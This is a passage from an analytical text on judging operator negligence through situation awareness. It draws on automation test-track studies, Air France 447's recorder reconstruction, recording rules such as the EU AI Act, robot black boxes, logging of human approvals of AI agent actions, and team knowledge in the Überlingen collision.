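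All 76 drivers in this test had been told that they must supervise the car and intervene. Sixty had also attended a half-hour class, which explained that the car did not detect objects on the road and included a video about this. Reminders on the dashboard kept their attention on the road, and half of the 60 had to keep their hands on the wheel. Yet 21 of the 76 (28%) hit the object while looking at it. Holding the wheel did not help. Nine of the 30 drivers who had to hold it crashed, compared with seven of the 30 who took the same class but could let go.

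In Endsley's terms, most of these drivers seem to have seen the object (level 1) but wrongly predicted what the car would do about it (level 3). One recalled thinking at first that the car might handle it. Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021) reanalysed the same drives in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* and reported that 95% of the drivers who crashed had expected the automation to act, despite having been told otherwise. Those who crashed reacted later at every stage, from the first look of surprise to braking, and some never touched the wheel.

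Only drivers who reported high trust in the car crashed, but they rated their trust afterwards, when having just been in a collision gave them a reason to say they had trusted the car. They were looking ahead in the last few seconds, but 70% of them had paid little visual attention to the road during the previous half hour, so it isn't quite right to describe them all as attentive. Victor and colleagues also acknowledge that some may have looked at the object without consciously seeing it.

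The setting limits how far the 28% generalizes. There was no other traffic, two test leaders sat in the back, and a few drivers said hitting the object would probably not have been dangerous. No group drove by hand, so the experiments cannot show how many would have crashed without automation.

*Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, a later simulator experiment from 2026, did compare people driving by hand with people supervising a Level 2 system, which steers and controls the speed while the driver remains responsible. Drivers supervising the system made their first relevant manoeuvre later and left less time before a collision. There was little sign that they were slower to look at the hazards, apart from one result that may have been chance. Most people driving by hand acted before a hazard had fully developed.

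Vasta and Biondi (2025) conducted a meta-analysis, *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, because earlier studies had disagreed about drivers' workload and how much they look away from the road. A lawyer could probably find a single experiment to support either side, so a judge should ask for the whole body of evidence or a test of the actual system.

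### Where awareness usually fails

In *Sources of Situation Awareness Errors in Aviation* (1996), Debra Jones and Mica Endsley classified 262 errors from incident reports that aviation staff had filed with a NASA reporting system. Their scheme separates information that was never available from available information that nobody monitored. The last column applies the scheme to the valve case.

| Level | What went wrong | Share of errors | Example |
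|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Information not available | 13.0% | The outlet pipe has no thermometer |
| 1 | Information hard to detect | 11.1% | A maintenance tag covers the reading |
| 1 | Information available but not monitored | 35.1% | The operator never opens the second screen |
| 1 | Information misperceived | 8.7% | The operator reads 120°C as 20°C |
| 1 | Information forgotten | 8.4% | The operator reads it at 10:02 and has forgotten by 10:06 |
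| 2 | Meaning not understood | 20.3% | The operator blames a faulty sensor |
| 3 | Future wrongly projected | 3.4% | The operator expects the leak to do no damage |

About a quarter of the errors (24.1%) involved information that was missing or hard to detect. More diligence would not have supplied the missing information and might not have revealed the rest. The largest group, failures to monitor information, includes both simple inattention and cases where other tasks had distracted or overloaded people. A judge who puts an operator in this group still has to find out what else the operator was dealing with.

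The percentages describe errors in reported incidents, not how often competent people make them, so we can't use them to estimate how likely a particular operator was to miss the thermometer. They may also understate errors of projection. Someone writing a report can easily say "I didn't see it", but may not realise that they saw it and expected the wrong thing. Projection errors made up 3.4% of this sample, yet they seem to explain most of the crashes on the test track.

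### How weakly awareness predicts performance

A high awareness score doesn't reliably predict good performance. Bakdash and five colleagues (2021) collected 678 results from 77 papers and found an average correlation of 0.26 between measures of awareness and performance. Awareness scores therefore accounted for roughly 7% of the variation in performance (0.26 squared). The plausible range for individual results ran from −0.15 to 0.60, so in some settings people with higher scores may perform slightly worse.

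*Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, is somewhat more favorable, describing the association with performance as moderate. Endsley's meta-analysis also found that SAGAT and SPAM predict performance. Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2020) object in *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification* that an earlier version of her analysis scored and selected results by their statistical significance. In small studies only the larger correlations reach significance, so selecting those results overestimates the true correlation.

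Bakdash and his colleagues think that major theories of situation awareness may need revision. For a judge, the weak correlation only rules out arguments such as "operators with this score usually prevent the damage, so this one would have prevented it too". At Three Mile Island, the operators may have stopped the leak without knowing about it, and people who know about a fault can still freeze or choose the wrong switch.

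Despite the weak correlation, it is still worth asking whether comparable operators knew one particular fact. An overall score combines dozens of facts, most of which have no bearing on a given accident. In the valve case, the right action depends on one fact, whether the relief valve has shut. To link knowledge of that fact with action, the researchers should record what each of the 20 operators does after the questions, or better, run a second group without any questions and count how many close the backup valve in time.

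### When most competent people miss the same thing

Suppose the second group does no better, and 16 of 20 qualified operators leave the backup valve open under the conditions of that night. How far can it count against the operator in the case that they also left it open?

The miss is very weak evidence about whether this operator was careless. Suppose a careless operator would miss the leak 95% of the time, and that before hearing about the miss, the judge thought there was a 20% chance that the operator was careless that night. The table shows how likely the judge should think carelessness is after hearing about the miss, depending on how often careful operators also miss the leak.

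| Careful operators who miss the leak | Chance that an operator who missed it was careless |
|---|---|
| 10% | 70% |
| 50% | 32% |
| 80% | 23% |

If 80% of careful operators miss the leak, the fact that this operator missed it should raise the judge's estimate of the probability that he was careless only from 20% to 23%. Nearly all the case for blame would have to come from other evidence, such as a habit of ignoring the second screen. This calculation needs a reliable miss rate, though, and testing 20 operators is not enough to establish one. If 4 of the 20 notice the leak, the true rate of noticing it could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 44%.

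Tests can also overestimate or underestimate how well operators would perform on the job. People in a simulator expect something to go wrong, so they are probably more alert than they would be on an ordinary night, and a cue that most of them miss is hard to notice. But they also know that nobody will get hurt, so they may not try as hard to prevent the damage, like some of the drivers on the test track.

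But a common failure may still be a failure. If every operator at the plant habitually trusted the lamp, a test of 20 of them would measure that habit, and judging an operator by the results would excuse it. In the American case *The T. J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive the weather warnings. Hardly any tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the court held the owner liable anyway, because a whole trade can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

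The reply is right about duties of inquiry, such as opening a screen that the procedure tells operators to open. At Three Mile Island everyone had neglected the rule about closing the block valve when the outlet pipe was hot. This may show that management tolerated the neglect, but it doesn't show that the rule was hard to follow. The reply is much weaker for norms of awareness, which require people to notice or realise something. If most qualified people fail to do so when they are trying, requiring it of one of them demands more than competence.

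The judge should look at how the four successful operators noticed the leak to tell which kind of failure it was. If all four opened the second screen because their training told them to check it after every release, and the other 16 had the same training, then the 16 could have known about the leak but skipped a step. If the four happened to glance at the right screen, or one of them had seen a stuck valve at another plant, their success came from luck or unusual experience and does not set a standard for other operators.

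The drivers on the test track fall somewhere in between. Nearly three-quarters of them avoided the object, so a driver who hit it failed at something most people managed after the same warnings, and it seems fair to call that an error. But more than a quarter of those who had heard in class that the car would not detect such objects still crashed, so it would be hard to call crashing the gross departure from reasonable care that criminal negligence requires.

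## Reconstructing what the operator could see from recorders and logs

Tests with other operators can show how hard a fault was to notice, but not whether this operator noticed it. For that, a judge needs records from the time of the accident, such as logs, voice recordings and crash recorder data. These usually contain much more than the operator could see, so treating them as a list of what the operator knew can easily lead to unfair blame.

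### Held, displayed and taken in

Suppose the log in the relief-valve case contains the entry "10:01:00, outlet temperature 120°C". The entry shows that the control system had the reading, but not that a screen displayed it, because the system logs every sensor whether or not anyone has opened the second screen. A judge needs separate evidence for what the system had, what it displayed and what the operator took in.

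One way to collect that evidence is to work through five steps:

1. Align the clocks. Find events that appear in more than one record, such as an alarm that is in the plant log and audible on a voice recording, and use them to put all the records on one timeline.
2. Rebuild the display second by second, including which screens were open, what each instrument showed and which alarms were sounding.
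3. Mark when the operator could first have perceived each cue, and when it stopped.
4. Add evidence of how the operator responded, such as where they looked, what they said and which controls they moved.
5. State what is still unknown.

Investigators should finish the first three steps before interpreting the fourth, partly to limit hindsight bias.

Clock errors can reverse a verdict on whether an operator noticed a problem in time. Suppose a valve alarm sounds at 10:01:00 according to the plant log but at 10:02:10 according to the control room's voice recorder. A later alarm shows the same 70-second gap. The judge needs this second alarm because one alarm alone can't show whether one clock is also running faster than the other. On the voice recording, the operator says "That pipe's hot" at 10:06:40, which seems too late to close the backup valve by the deadline of 10:06:00 plant time. On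 the plant's clock, the operator said it at 10:05:30, half a minute before the deadline.

### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by BEA, France's civil aviation accident investigator, is a detailed example of this kind of reconstruction. BEA does not apportion blame, so its conclusions about what the crew understood are not findings of fault.

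The autopilot disconnected at 2:10:05 (UTC) after the airspeed readings became wrong, probably because ice crystals had blocked the Pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed. The captain was resting, so two copilots had to fly by hand. The one in the right-hand seat, who was flying, pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed from 35,000 feet to about 38,000 and stalled, meaning its wings met the air at too steep an angle to hold it up. It was still stalled when it hit the sea at 2:14:28.

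Searchers recovered the recorders from a depth of 3,900 metres, 23 months after the crash. The flight data recorder held about 1,300 parameters, and the voice recorder held two hours of cockpit sound. At first the voice tracks were a few dozen seconds too short because the manufacturer's reader used the wrong start and end points. The investigators read the memory chips directly and rebuilt the files in the right order. They then used the alarms, especially the stall warning, to align the two recordings to within about a tenth of a second.

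#### Rebuilding the displays

The flight data recorder stored the airspeed on the left-hand pilot's display and on a standby instrument, but normally not the airspeed on the right-hand display, which the pilot flying was using. If the left-hand speed became invalid, the recorder stored the right-hand speed in its place without marking the change, so someone reading the data could mistake it for the left-hand speed.

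To fill the gap, BEA combined the flight data with the memory of two flight-guidance computers and maintenance messages that the aircraft transmitted. The right-hand probe had begun to freeze by 2:10:05 and had cleared for good by 2:10:46. It cleared at least once in between, but the investigators couldn't tell for how long. They published two versions, one with the longest possible blockage and one with the shortest, and did not claim that either was more likely. They estimated that the right-hand speed was wrong for at most 61 seconds, compared with 29 seconds for the left. A judge faced with a similar gap should also work with a range and check whether the verdict would be the same at both ends.

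Each pilot's display also had a flight director, a pair of crossbars that show how to steer. The recorder stored whether the crossbars were visible but not where they were, so the investigators had to calculate their positions. The crossbars disappeared and came back several times. When they returned at 2:10:47, four seconds before the main stall warning, they were set for a climb of 1,400 feet a minute. BEA thinks the pilot was probably trying to follow the crossbars, which could explain why he pulled the nose up during a stall. The recorded data alone show no apparent reason for him to pull up.

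The screen for fault messages had room for only seven lines, and its contents depended on whether the pilots had cleared earlier messages. Nobody on the recording mentions clearing any, so the investigators assumed in their reconstruction that the pilots had cleared none. But the crew never received a clear message that the computers had found the airspeeds inconsistent, which was the most useful fact about the failure.

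#### How the stall warning started and stopped

The stall warning was a synthetic voice saying "Stall, stall" together with a cricket sound. It depended mainly on the angle of attack, the angle at which the air meets the wings. The aircraft recorded this angle but did not display it directly to the pilots.

| Time | What the crew could hear | Why it started and stopped |
|---|---|---|
| 2:10:10 and 2:10:13 | Two bursts of less than a second each | The angle of attack passed the warning's threshold, but then false low speeds probably raised the threshold |
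| 2:10:51 to 2:11:45 | A continuous warning for 54 seconds | The angle passed the threshold again, and the warning stopped when the system rejected its own angle readings |
| After 2:11:45 | Ten more warnings | The system accepted and rejected the readings in turn |

The flight data recorder's stall-warning parameter did not register the first two bursts of the warning because they were too short, and the investigators identified them from the voice recording. A judge who relied on that parameter would wrongly conclude that the crew had no warning until 2:10:51.

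The later interruptions came from a design rule under which the system treated the angle readings as invalid and silenced the warning whenever the measured speed fell below 60 knots, even though the aircraft was deep in a stall. Lowering the nose, the correct response, could make the readings valid again and set off the warning, so the warning was now misleading to anyone relying on it. On at least two occasions the pilot flying seems to have responded to the warning by raising the nose, and it stopped.

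The captain needs a separate timeline because he returned to the cockpit at 2:11:42, about three seconds before the continuous warning ended. BEA thinks he heard it on his way in, but from then on he heard only fragments, mixed with another alarm and his colleagues' voices.

The copilots may not have registered the main stall warning. An altitude alert had sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before it. There was also no specific visual signal of the stall, because the markings for the lowest safe speed had disappeared. The BEA cites research suggesting that people with a heavy workload may fail to register a sound that conflicts with what they see.

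#### What the crew understood

The pilot who was not flying said "we've lost the speeds" at 2:10:16, so the crew had noticed a problem with the speed display within about 11 seconds. He could have meant either the airspeed or the markings for the speed limits. Neither copilot mentioned the stall warning or the shaking that probably began about two seconds after it.

When the main warning sounded, the pilot flying set full thrust, which could be a response to a stall. But 51 seconds later he said "I have the impression we have speed", then cut the thrust to idle and tried to extend the speed brakes, as if the aircraft were going too fast. He may have taken the shaking for a sign of excessive speed, as his training had partly taught him to. The investigators also calculated that an arrow on his display indicated acceleration around the time the warning began.

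BEA concluded that the crew "never understood that they were stalling". The evidence for this is good, because in more than three and a half minutes nobody named the stall or carried out the recovery procedure. The recordings don't establish why. The pilots may never have registered the stall warning (Endsley's level 1), or may have heard it and dismissed it as false (level 2). Both explanations are consistent with the recordings, and the report leaves both open.

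Earlier flights provide some evidence. BEA studied 13 on which Airbus crews had lost reliable airspeed readings while cruising. None of the crews seems to have applied the procedure for unreliable airspeed, and in a wider set of 17 cases, many of those who heard a stall warning thought it inconsistent with the situation. BEA therefore expected other crews to ignore the first brief stall warnings as well. But all 13 aircraft stayed within their safe limits, so these flights are a poor guide to how a competent crew would respond to a warning that lasted 54 seconds.

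Marks under the right-hand seat showed that it was in a normal position for a pilot of that build. The investigators were therefore reasonably certain that an awkward posture had not caused the pilot's nose-up inputs.

The table separates the three kinds of evidence for four of the cues.

| Cue | What the recorders held | What the crew could perceive | Evidence that they took it in |
|---|---|---|---|
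| Loss of airspeed | Left-hand and standby speeds | Wrong speeds on all three displays, for different periods | Both copilots mentioned it |
| Main stall warning | Yes | 54 seconds of sound, with no specific visual signal | Nobody mentioned it, and the pilot's actions were contradictory |
| Angle of attack | Yes | Not displayed | None |
| Flight director | Whether the crossbars were visible | An instruction to climb | The aircraft's pitch stayed close to the crossbars |

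Nobody knows exactly what the right-hand display showed throughout the first minute, whether either copilot tried to re-engage the autopilot, or why the pilot flying kept raising the nose. The voice recording contains no signs of fatigue, but the investigators could not find out how much the pilots had slept in Rio. These gaps do not justify assuming the worst about the crew.

#### The recommended changes

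BEA recommended that regulators require aircraft to record the right-hand pilot's flight displays and the position of the crossbars, and consider requiring data from every speed and motion sensor the aircraft's systems use. It also repeated an older recommendation for an image recorder with a view of the whole instrument panel. It complained that investigators had been making such recommendations for ten years without real progress.

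With an image recorder, investigators could have answered most of the questions about what was on the displays without calculations or assumptions. It would have helped them much less in determining whether the copilots heard the warning and disbelieved it.

### Cameras, gaze and privacy

To find out where an operator was looking, investigators would need a camera or eye tracker pointing at the operator. The results are easy to over-interpret. Suppose an eye tracker in the valve case is accurate to within two degrees and the operator sits 70 centimetres from the screen. The possible error on the screen is then

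70 × tan 2° ≈ 2.4 centimetres

If the pressure reading is two centimetres from the outlet temperature, eye-tracking data cannot show which of them the operator looked at. A judge should ask for the tracker's margin of error before accepting a claim that the operator "looked at the thermometer". Even an operator who did look at it may not have understood what it showed, as happened in the crashes on the Swedish test track.

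Recording people at work also raises a problem of trust. When BEA asked for image recorders, it also asked for very strict rules on who may view the images. A 1974 protocol between Air France and its staff's professional bodies prevented the airline from using routine flight data to monitor individual crew members. Staff who expect an employer to search recordings for their mistakes have good reason to oppose cameras. But a ban on recording can also hurt operators, because the missing images might have shown that the display misled them. It seems fairer to allow recording but use the recordings only to investigate serious accidents.

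### What recorders have to store

Most recording rules require far more detail about what the machine did than about what the operator could perceive. The flight data recorder on Air France 447 could hold at least 25 hours of data and the voice recorder at least two hours of sound. International standards have since raised the voice requirement to 25 hours for newly built large airliners. A longer voice recording keeps early remarks and alarms from being overwritten, but it does not show what was on a display.

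Cars store much less. The American rule on event data recorders, Part 563 of the federal motor vehicle regulations, covers items such as speed, braking and seat-belt use, and includes five seconds of data from before the crash. Regulators adopted an extension to 20 seconds in December 2024. Five seconds of data may show when a driver braked, but not whether the car displayed a warning ten seconds before the crash.

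UN Regulation 157 requires automated lane-keeping systems, which steer and control speed in place of the driver, to have a separate recorder for the status of the automation. The recorder stores the times of events such as the system switching on or off, issuing a request for the driver to take over, or beginning an emergency manoeuvre. These records can settle whether the person or the system was driving at a given moment. They can also show how long the driver had to respond to a request, but not whether the driver noticed it.

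Once the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk AI systems apply, Article 12 will require these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, including events that help to identify risks. Articles 19 and 26 will require providers and deployers (the organisations that use the systems) to keep any logs they control for at least six months.

These articles do not generally require a copy of what the person overseeing the system saw. Article 12 is most specific about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist. The log must include the input that produced a match and identify the people who verified it. A judge could then find out who approved a false match and which image the system used, but the log might not show how large or clear the image was on that person's screen, or how long they spent on it.

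### The ethical black box

Alan Winfield, a roboticist at the Bristol Robotics Lab, and Marina Jirotka, a computer scientist at Oxford, have proposed an "ethical black box", a robot equivalent of the flight data recorder. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) describes how it might work in a robot with an "ethical governor", a component that handles the robot's ethical reasoning. The box would record all the relevant data, including the governor's internal states just before an accident. An investigator could then discover "exactly why the robot made an incorrect decision".

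That claim is plausible for a robot that follows explicit rules. If the governor compares three actions and gives each a score, an investigator can explain its choice from the recorded scores. The claim is much less plausible for a robot controlled by a large neural network, because an investigator could have a complete record of the network's internal states and still be unable to interpret them.

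*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) presents a draft open standard for a data recorder in robots that interact with people. The recorder, a device or software module, would securely store what the robot sensed, what its motors and other actuators did, and its control decisions. Investigators could use the data to examine near misses as well as accidents.

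Data of this kind cover the robot's side of an accident, and investigators also need witnesses to learn about the person's side. *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes an accident staged by volunteers, one of them wearing a powered frame that supports the upper body. Other volunteers then interviewed the wearer and the witnesses, and considered their testimony alongside the black box data to establish what happened, why, and how to prevent it from happening again.

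Staged accidents are a sensible way to test a recorder because the organisers know what happened and can compare the investigators' findings with it. They are a weaker test of testimony, since volunteers in a role play have no job or reputation to protect.

### What a log would need to show about an AI agent's reviewer

A person's approval of an AI agent's actions may appear in the log only as "approved, 14:03:22". If the log also contains the full action, it can make the reviewer look more careless than they were.

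Suppose an agent asks to run a script of 400 lines. The reviewer's screen shows the first 20, and the command that deletes the company's files is on line 310. The reviewer approves the request after four seconds. A log that contains the whole script suggests that the reviewer had the dangerous line in front of them, when they would have had to open the script and scroll down to find it. To show what the reviewer saw, the log would also need:

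- the request as it appeared on the screen, including anything the software had shortened or hidden;
- a copy of the script as it was at that moment, because the agent may change the file later;
- the times at which the request appeared and the reviewer answered, and how many other requests were waiting;
- whether the reviewer opened the script or any other details;
- whether the approval came from the reviewer, an automated reviewer or a standing permission such as "YOLO mode";
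- an identifier that links the approval to what the agent then did.

The timestamps are especially useful because they limit how much the reviewer could have read. At 240 words a minute, a person reads about 16 words in four seconds, so this reviewer cannot have read the script after the request appeared. They might have read it earlier in another window, which is one reason to log what they opened. A long delay proves much less, because the reviewer may have been doing something else.

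A reviewer who approved a script in four seconds is much harder to excuse if the first line on the screen was a warning that the script deletes files than if nothing on the screen indicated the danger. Recording the reviewer's whole screen would provide some of this evidence, but it would also capture passwords and private messages, so it is better to store only the request and the reviewer's responses to it.

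### Records in the hands of an interested party

The company that made or ran the system often has the only copy of the logs and the only software that can decode them. It may also be a defendant, with an interest in showing that the operator had every warning. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a lawsuit over a fatal crash involving Autopilot, the parties also disputed the recovery of the car's data.

The problem can arise without any dishonesty, as the missing seconds on Air France 447's voice recorder showed. A judge should therefore ask for the raw data and the decoding method, and have someone independent repeat the decoding. It also helps to copy the logs immediately after an accident and give a third party a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the file that will almost certainly change if the file is altered. A matching hash shows that nobody has changed the file since then, but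 not that it was complete or accurate when it was copied.

If part of a log is missing, the judge should ask who controlled it. The gap should not count in favor of an operator who deleted the record of what was on the screen, or against one who never had access to the log. A company that failed to record its own displays has a weak basis for insisting that the warning was there.

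## Judging teams whose members each knew part of the situation

Control room records may contain all the information needed to prevent an accident, even though nobody in the room knew all of it. A judge who reads "they knew" in an accusation has to ask whether this is true of the whole team, one member or nobody.

Suppose the relief-valve plant divides the work between two people with radios. The operator can see the lamp and controls the backup valve, but has no thermometer. A colleague near the outlet pipe can see the thermometer but has no controls. The relief valve sticks open and the thermometer reads high from 10:01, but the colleague does not radio the operator. The operator leaves the backup valve open past 10:06, and the damage follows.

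### What a team can know

In *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, Halpern and Moses (1990) rank the ways a group can know something. They wrote about computer networks, but the ranking also applies to people. The table lists the kinds of knowledge from weakest to strongest, and each kind implies those above it.

| Kind of knowledge | What it requires | How the team might have it |
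|---|---|---|
| Distributed | Someone who knew everything the members know would know it | The colleague reads 120°C but has never learned the limit, and the operator knows the limit but not the temperature |
| Individual | At least one member knows it | The colleague also knows the limit, and so knows that the relief valve is stuck |
| Shared | Every member knows it | The colleague reports the leak by radio and the operator hears |
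| Common | Everyone knows it, knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end | The two stand at the pipe and watch each other read the thermometer |

Knowledge is shared when everyone on a team has it, and becomes common only when everyone also knows that everyone has it, knows that everyone knows this, and so on without end. If a colleague reports a leak and the operator hears the report, both know about the leak, but the colleague doesn't yet know that the operator knows. The colleague would learn this if the operator acknowledged the report.

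A puzzle about muddy children shows why such steps can matter. Alice and Bob both have mud on their foreheads, and each can see only the other's. Their father announces that at least one of them is muddy, then repeatedly asks whether either child can prove that their own forehead is muddy. Both answer no the first time. Alice reasons that if her forehead were clean, Bob would have seen no mud and answered yes. Bob reasons the same way about his, so both answer yes the second time.

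Both children could already see what the father told them, but before he spoke, Alice didn't know that Bob knew it, because she thought her own forehead might be clean. Telling each child separately would not have helped. Similarly, an announcement over a plant's loudspeakers can achieve more than a private call to each person.

### Blaming the pair but neither member

Naumov and Tao define blame for groups as well as individuals. A group is blamable for an outcome if the outcome happened and the members had a combination of actions that would have prevented it in every state the group could not tell apart from the real one. The group can tell two states apart if any member can, so the definition uses distributed knowledge.

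| Who | States they could not tell apart | Action that prevents the damage in all of them | Blamable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Relief valve shut, relief valve stuck open | None | No |
| Colleague | Stuck open only | None, because the colleague controls nothing | No |
| Both together | Stuck open only | The operator closes the backup valve | Yes |

There is a good reason to accept that a team can be at fault even when no single member knew enough. Otherwise, a company could protect itself by dividing the displays among its staff until nobody knew enough.

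The objection is that the two never pooled their knowledge. The definition assumes that pooling takes no time or effort, so it holds the team to all the available information. In practice, the colleague needs a working radio and some reason to think that the operator lacks the reading. If a call takes 30 seconds and both people know who can see what, a competent team could have learned about the leak in time, and it seems fair to say that this team should have. That judgment is much less fair if the colleague reasonably believed that the control room had its own thermometer. A judge should therefore treat the call as a step in the team's plan and ask whether competent people would have made the call.

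Even when a team is fairly blamed, its individual members may not be to blame. Naumov and Tao allow a blamable group to include more people than were needed to prevent the harm. If the operator and the colleague are blamable together, the group is still blamable when the canteen cook is added. Blame for different harms can also combine. If one worker knew how to prevent a leak and another knew how to prevent a fire, the two are jointly blamable for "a leak or a fire" even if only the leak happened.

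Naumov and Tao defend their choice by appealing to ordinary usage, in which people can blame millennials for the decline of American cheese without implying that no millennial likes it. Blaming a group in this way is harmless unless an employer uses "the night shift was to blame" as a reason to discipline everyone on it. A verdict against the team may justify new procedures or compensation from the company, but punishing one employee requires evidence about what that employee did or failed to do.

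### The duty to warn

The colleague knew about the leak and said nothing, so the obvious question is whether they are responsible. *Duty to Warn in Strategic Games* (Naumov and Tao, 2019) analyses this kind of responsibility using a Californian murder case. In 1969, Prosenjit Poddar told a psychiatrist at a university clinic that he intended to kill Tatiana Tarasoff, and less than two months later he did. The psychiatrist had told the campus police. In the paper's simplified version of the case, Tarasoff's parents could have saved her by taking her on holiday in the right month, but only the university knew which month that was.

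Like the driver who could not tell the truck's speed, the parents are not blamable. The university is blamable in a different sense, because it knew how the parents could have prevented the death. Naumov and Tao write this as B with two groups attached, C for those who knew and D for those who could act:

B_C^D φ means that the harm φ happened and that D had a combination of actions that would have prevented φ in every state C could not tell apart from the real one.

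If C and D are the same group, this is the ordinary definition of blame. The valve case also meets the definition, with the colleague as C and the operator as D, because the colleague could tell that closing the backup valve was the right action.

The definition does not take the warning itself into account, so it gives the same result whether the colleague's radio was dead, the operator ignored the colleague's call, or the operator already knew about the leak from someone else. A judge should use it to identify who might have had a duty to warn, then ask whether that person could have reached the operator in time and had reason to think a warning was needed.

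Naumov and Tao's definition also covers only what people knew. In the 1976 Tarasoff case, the California Supreme Court went further, holding that therapists must take reasonable care to protect an intended victim if they determine, or by the standards of their profession *should* determine, that a patient is seriously dangerous. A colleague whose job was to read the thermometer, but who never looked at it, might breach a similar duty without meeting the definition.

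The knowledge needed to give a warning can be split between people. Suppose one colleague sees the temperature and another sees the pressure, and only the two readings together reveal a leak. Neither colleague alone knows how the operator could prevent the damage, but together they do. Naumov and Tao describe four ways to limit blame to the smallest relevant group. One is to identify the smallest group that knew what the operator should do, here the two colleagues together. This gives a judge a starting point but doesn't single out one person to blame, so the judge still has to find out which colleague should have spoken first.

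### Coordinated action and read-backs

One person can close the backup valve, so it is enough for that person to know about the leak. Some jobs are harder because two people must act together. Suppose two operators in separate rooms must close their valves at the same moment, because closing only one valve would burst a pipe.

According to *An Epistemic Analysis of Random Coordinated Attack* (2026), Jim Gray formalised the coordinated attack problem in 1978, and it was the first problem in distributed computing to be proved unsolvable. Two generals are camped on either side of an enemy. They will win if they attack together, but either will lose if he attacks alone, so neither will attack unless he is sure the other will too. They can communicate only by a messenger, whom the enemy might capture.

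General A sends a message proposing an attack at dawn. B receives it, but A cannot be sure of that, so B sends an acknowledgement. Now B cannot be sure that the acknowledgement arrived, so A has to acknowledge it, and so on. The proof that no number of messages is enough is short:

1. If no message arrives, B does not know about the plan, so the generals cannot attack together.
2. Suppose some number of delivered messages is enough, and take the smallest such number. Whoever sends the last message attacks without knowing whether it has arrived.
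3. Since neither general ever attacks alone, the other must attack even if that message is lost. The last message was therefore unnecessary, and a smaller number would have been enough, which contradicts step 2.

Halpern and Moses explain the result in terms of common knowledge. They prove that if a plan guarantees a joint attack, then whenever the generals attack, it is common knowledge between them that they are attacking. But messages that might not arrive can never create common knowledge. Even reliable messages cannot create it if their exact arrival times are uncertain, so strictly speaking, people never gain common knowledge of anything new by talking to each other.

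People do manage to act together, so most real tasks must require less. Halpern and Moses discuss weaker goals, such as a high probability that both sides will act, or a guarantee that everyone will act within a short time of each other.

Read-back serves the first of these goals. The person who receives an instruction repeats it, and the sender checks the repetition. Suppose one radio call in 20 is lost. If the colleague calls once and hears nothing back by design, there is a 5% chance that the operator never hears the warning and the colleague never finds out. If the colleague instead repeats the call until the operator reads it back, up to three times, the chance that the operator hears none of them is

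0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.000125

or one in 8,000. This assumes that the losses are independent, which they would not be if the radio were dead. But even then, the silence would tell the colleague to try something else.

When an operator reads a message back, the colleague who sent it knows that the operator received it, but the operator may not know that the colleague heard the reply. That uncertainty doesn't excuse the operator for leaving a backup valve open, because the operator can close it alone. It might excuse one of two operators for failing to act if both had to act at the same moment.

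People can also coordinate without sending messages if they have learned the same rule. Licensed drivers, for example, all know what a red traffic light means and expect each other to know it. Someone who follows such a rule relies on others having learned it too, so an investigator should check what each of them was taught.

### Team awareness and distributed awareness

Human-factors researchers disagree about whether awareness belongs to people or to the whole system. Endsley attributes it to individuals. She defines team situation awareness as the degree to which every member has the awareness their job requires. Shared situation awareness is the degree to which members have the same understanding of what their jobs have in common.

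On her account, the colleague's perfect knowledge of the temperature does not make up for the operator's ignorance, because the operator has to decide about the backup valve. This helps a judge assign individual blame. The judge can list what each person needed to know for their job, find who lacked some of that knowledge, and ask who was supposed to provide it. But the result depends on how the employer divided the work, and an employer may have given nobody the job of passing on the temperature.

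Salmon, Walker and Stanton argue in *Broken components versus broken systems* that awareness belongs to the system as a whole, including its documents and machines. They call this distributed situation awareness. They study "transactions", in which information passes between people or between people and objects, instead of trying to measure what is in someone's head. In their view, if the information someone needed was in the system but never reached them, the system lost awareness, not the individual.

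Salmon and colleagues' main example is a 2007 collision at a railway crossing near Kerang, Australia. A truck hit a passenger train, killing 11 people on the train. The official investigation found that the warning devices and the road and rail infrastructure had played no causal role. Prosecutors charged the truck driver, but a jury acquitted him. Salmon and colleagues point out that he had driven the route weekly for seven years without meeting a train, that physical features hid the approaching train, and that reports of earlier near misses had not circulated properly. He checked the warning lights but did not perceive them as flashing.

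These facts are good reasons to doubt that the driver was careless. They also show that other people may have contributed, such as whoever failed to pass on reports of the near misses, whom an investigation focused on the driver would miss. But Salmon and colleagues go too far when they conclude that the loss of awareness was the system's fault and not the driver's. A driver who was reading a text message could have come to the same crossing, with the same history, and a judge needs to be able to treat the two drivers differently.

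Distributed awareness and distributed knowledge both describe information that a system or group holds but has not brought together. Naumov and Tao use this idea to blame the group, while Salmon and colleagues use it to excuse the individual. These conclusions are compatible, but neither establishes what a particular person could have found out or passed on.

### The Überlingen collision

On 1 July 2002, a Tupolev Tu-154M passenger jet and a Boeing 757 cargo jet collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. Controllers in Zurich working for the Swiss company Skyguide were responsible for that airspace. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's air accident investigator, the BFU, reconstructs what happened but does not assign blame.

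#### What each party knew

Only one controller was working in Zurich because the other had gone to rest, a practice management had tolerated for years. The remaining controller used two radio frequencies at neighbouring workstations and moved between them. Technicians working on the computer system that night had disabled the visual conflict alert and the main telephone lines. The backup telephone system had a fault, and the controller tried seven times to call Friedrichshafen airport about a delayed aircraft.

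At 21:33:24, 128 seconds before the collision, an alarm warned controllers at the neighbouring centre in Karlsruhe that the two aircraft were converging. They tried to telephone Zurich 11 times without getting through. Nobody had told them about the work in Zurich, although Skyguide's manual required the company to coordinate the telephone shutdown with its neighbours.

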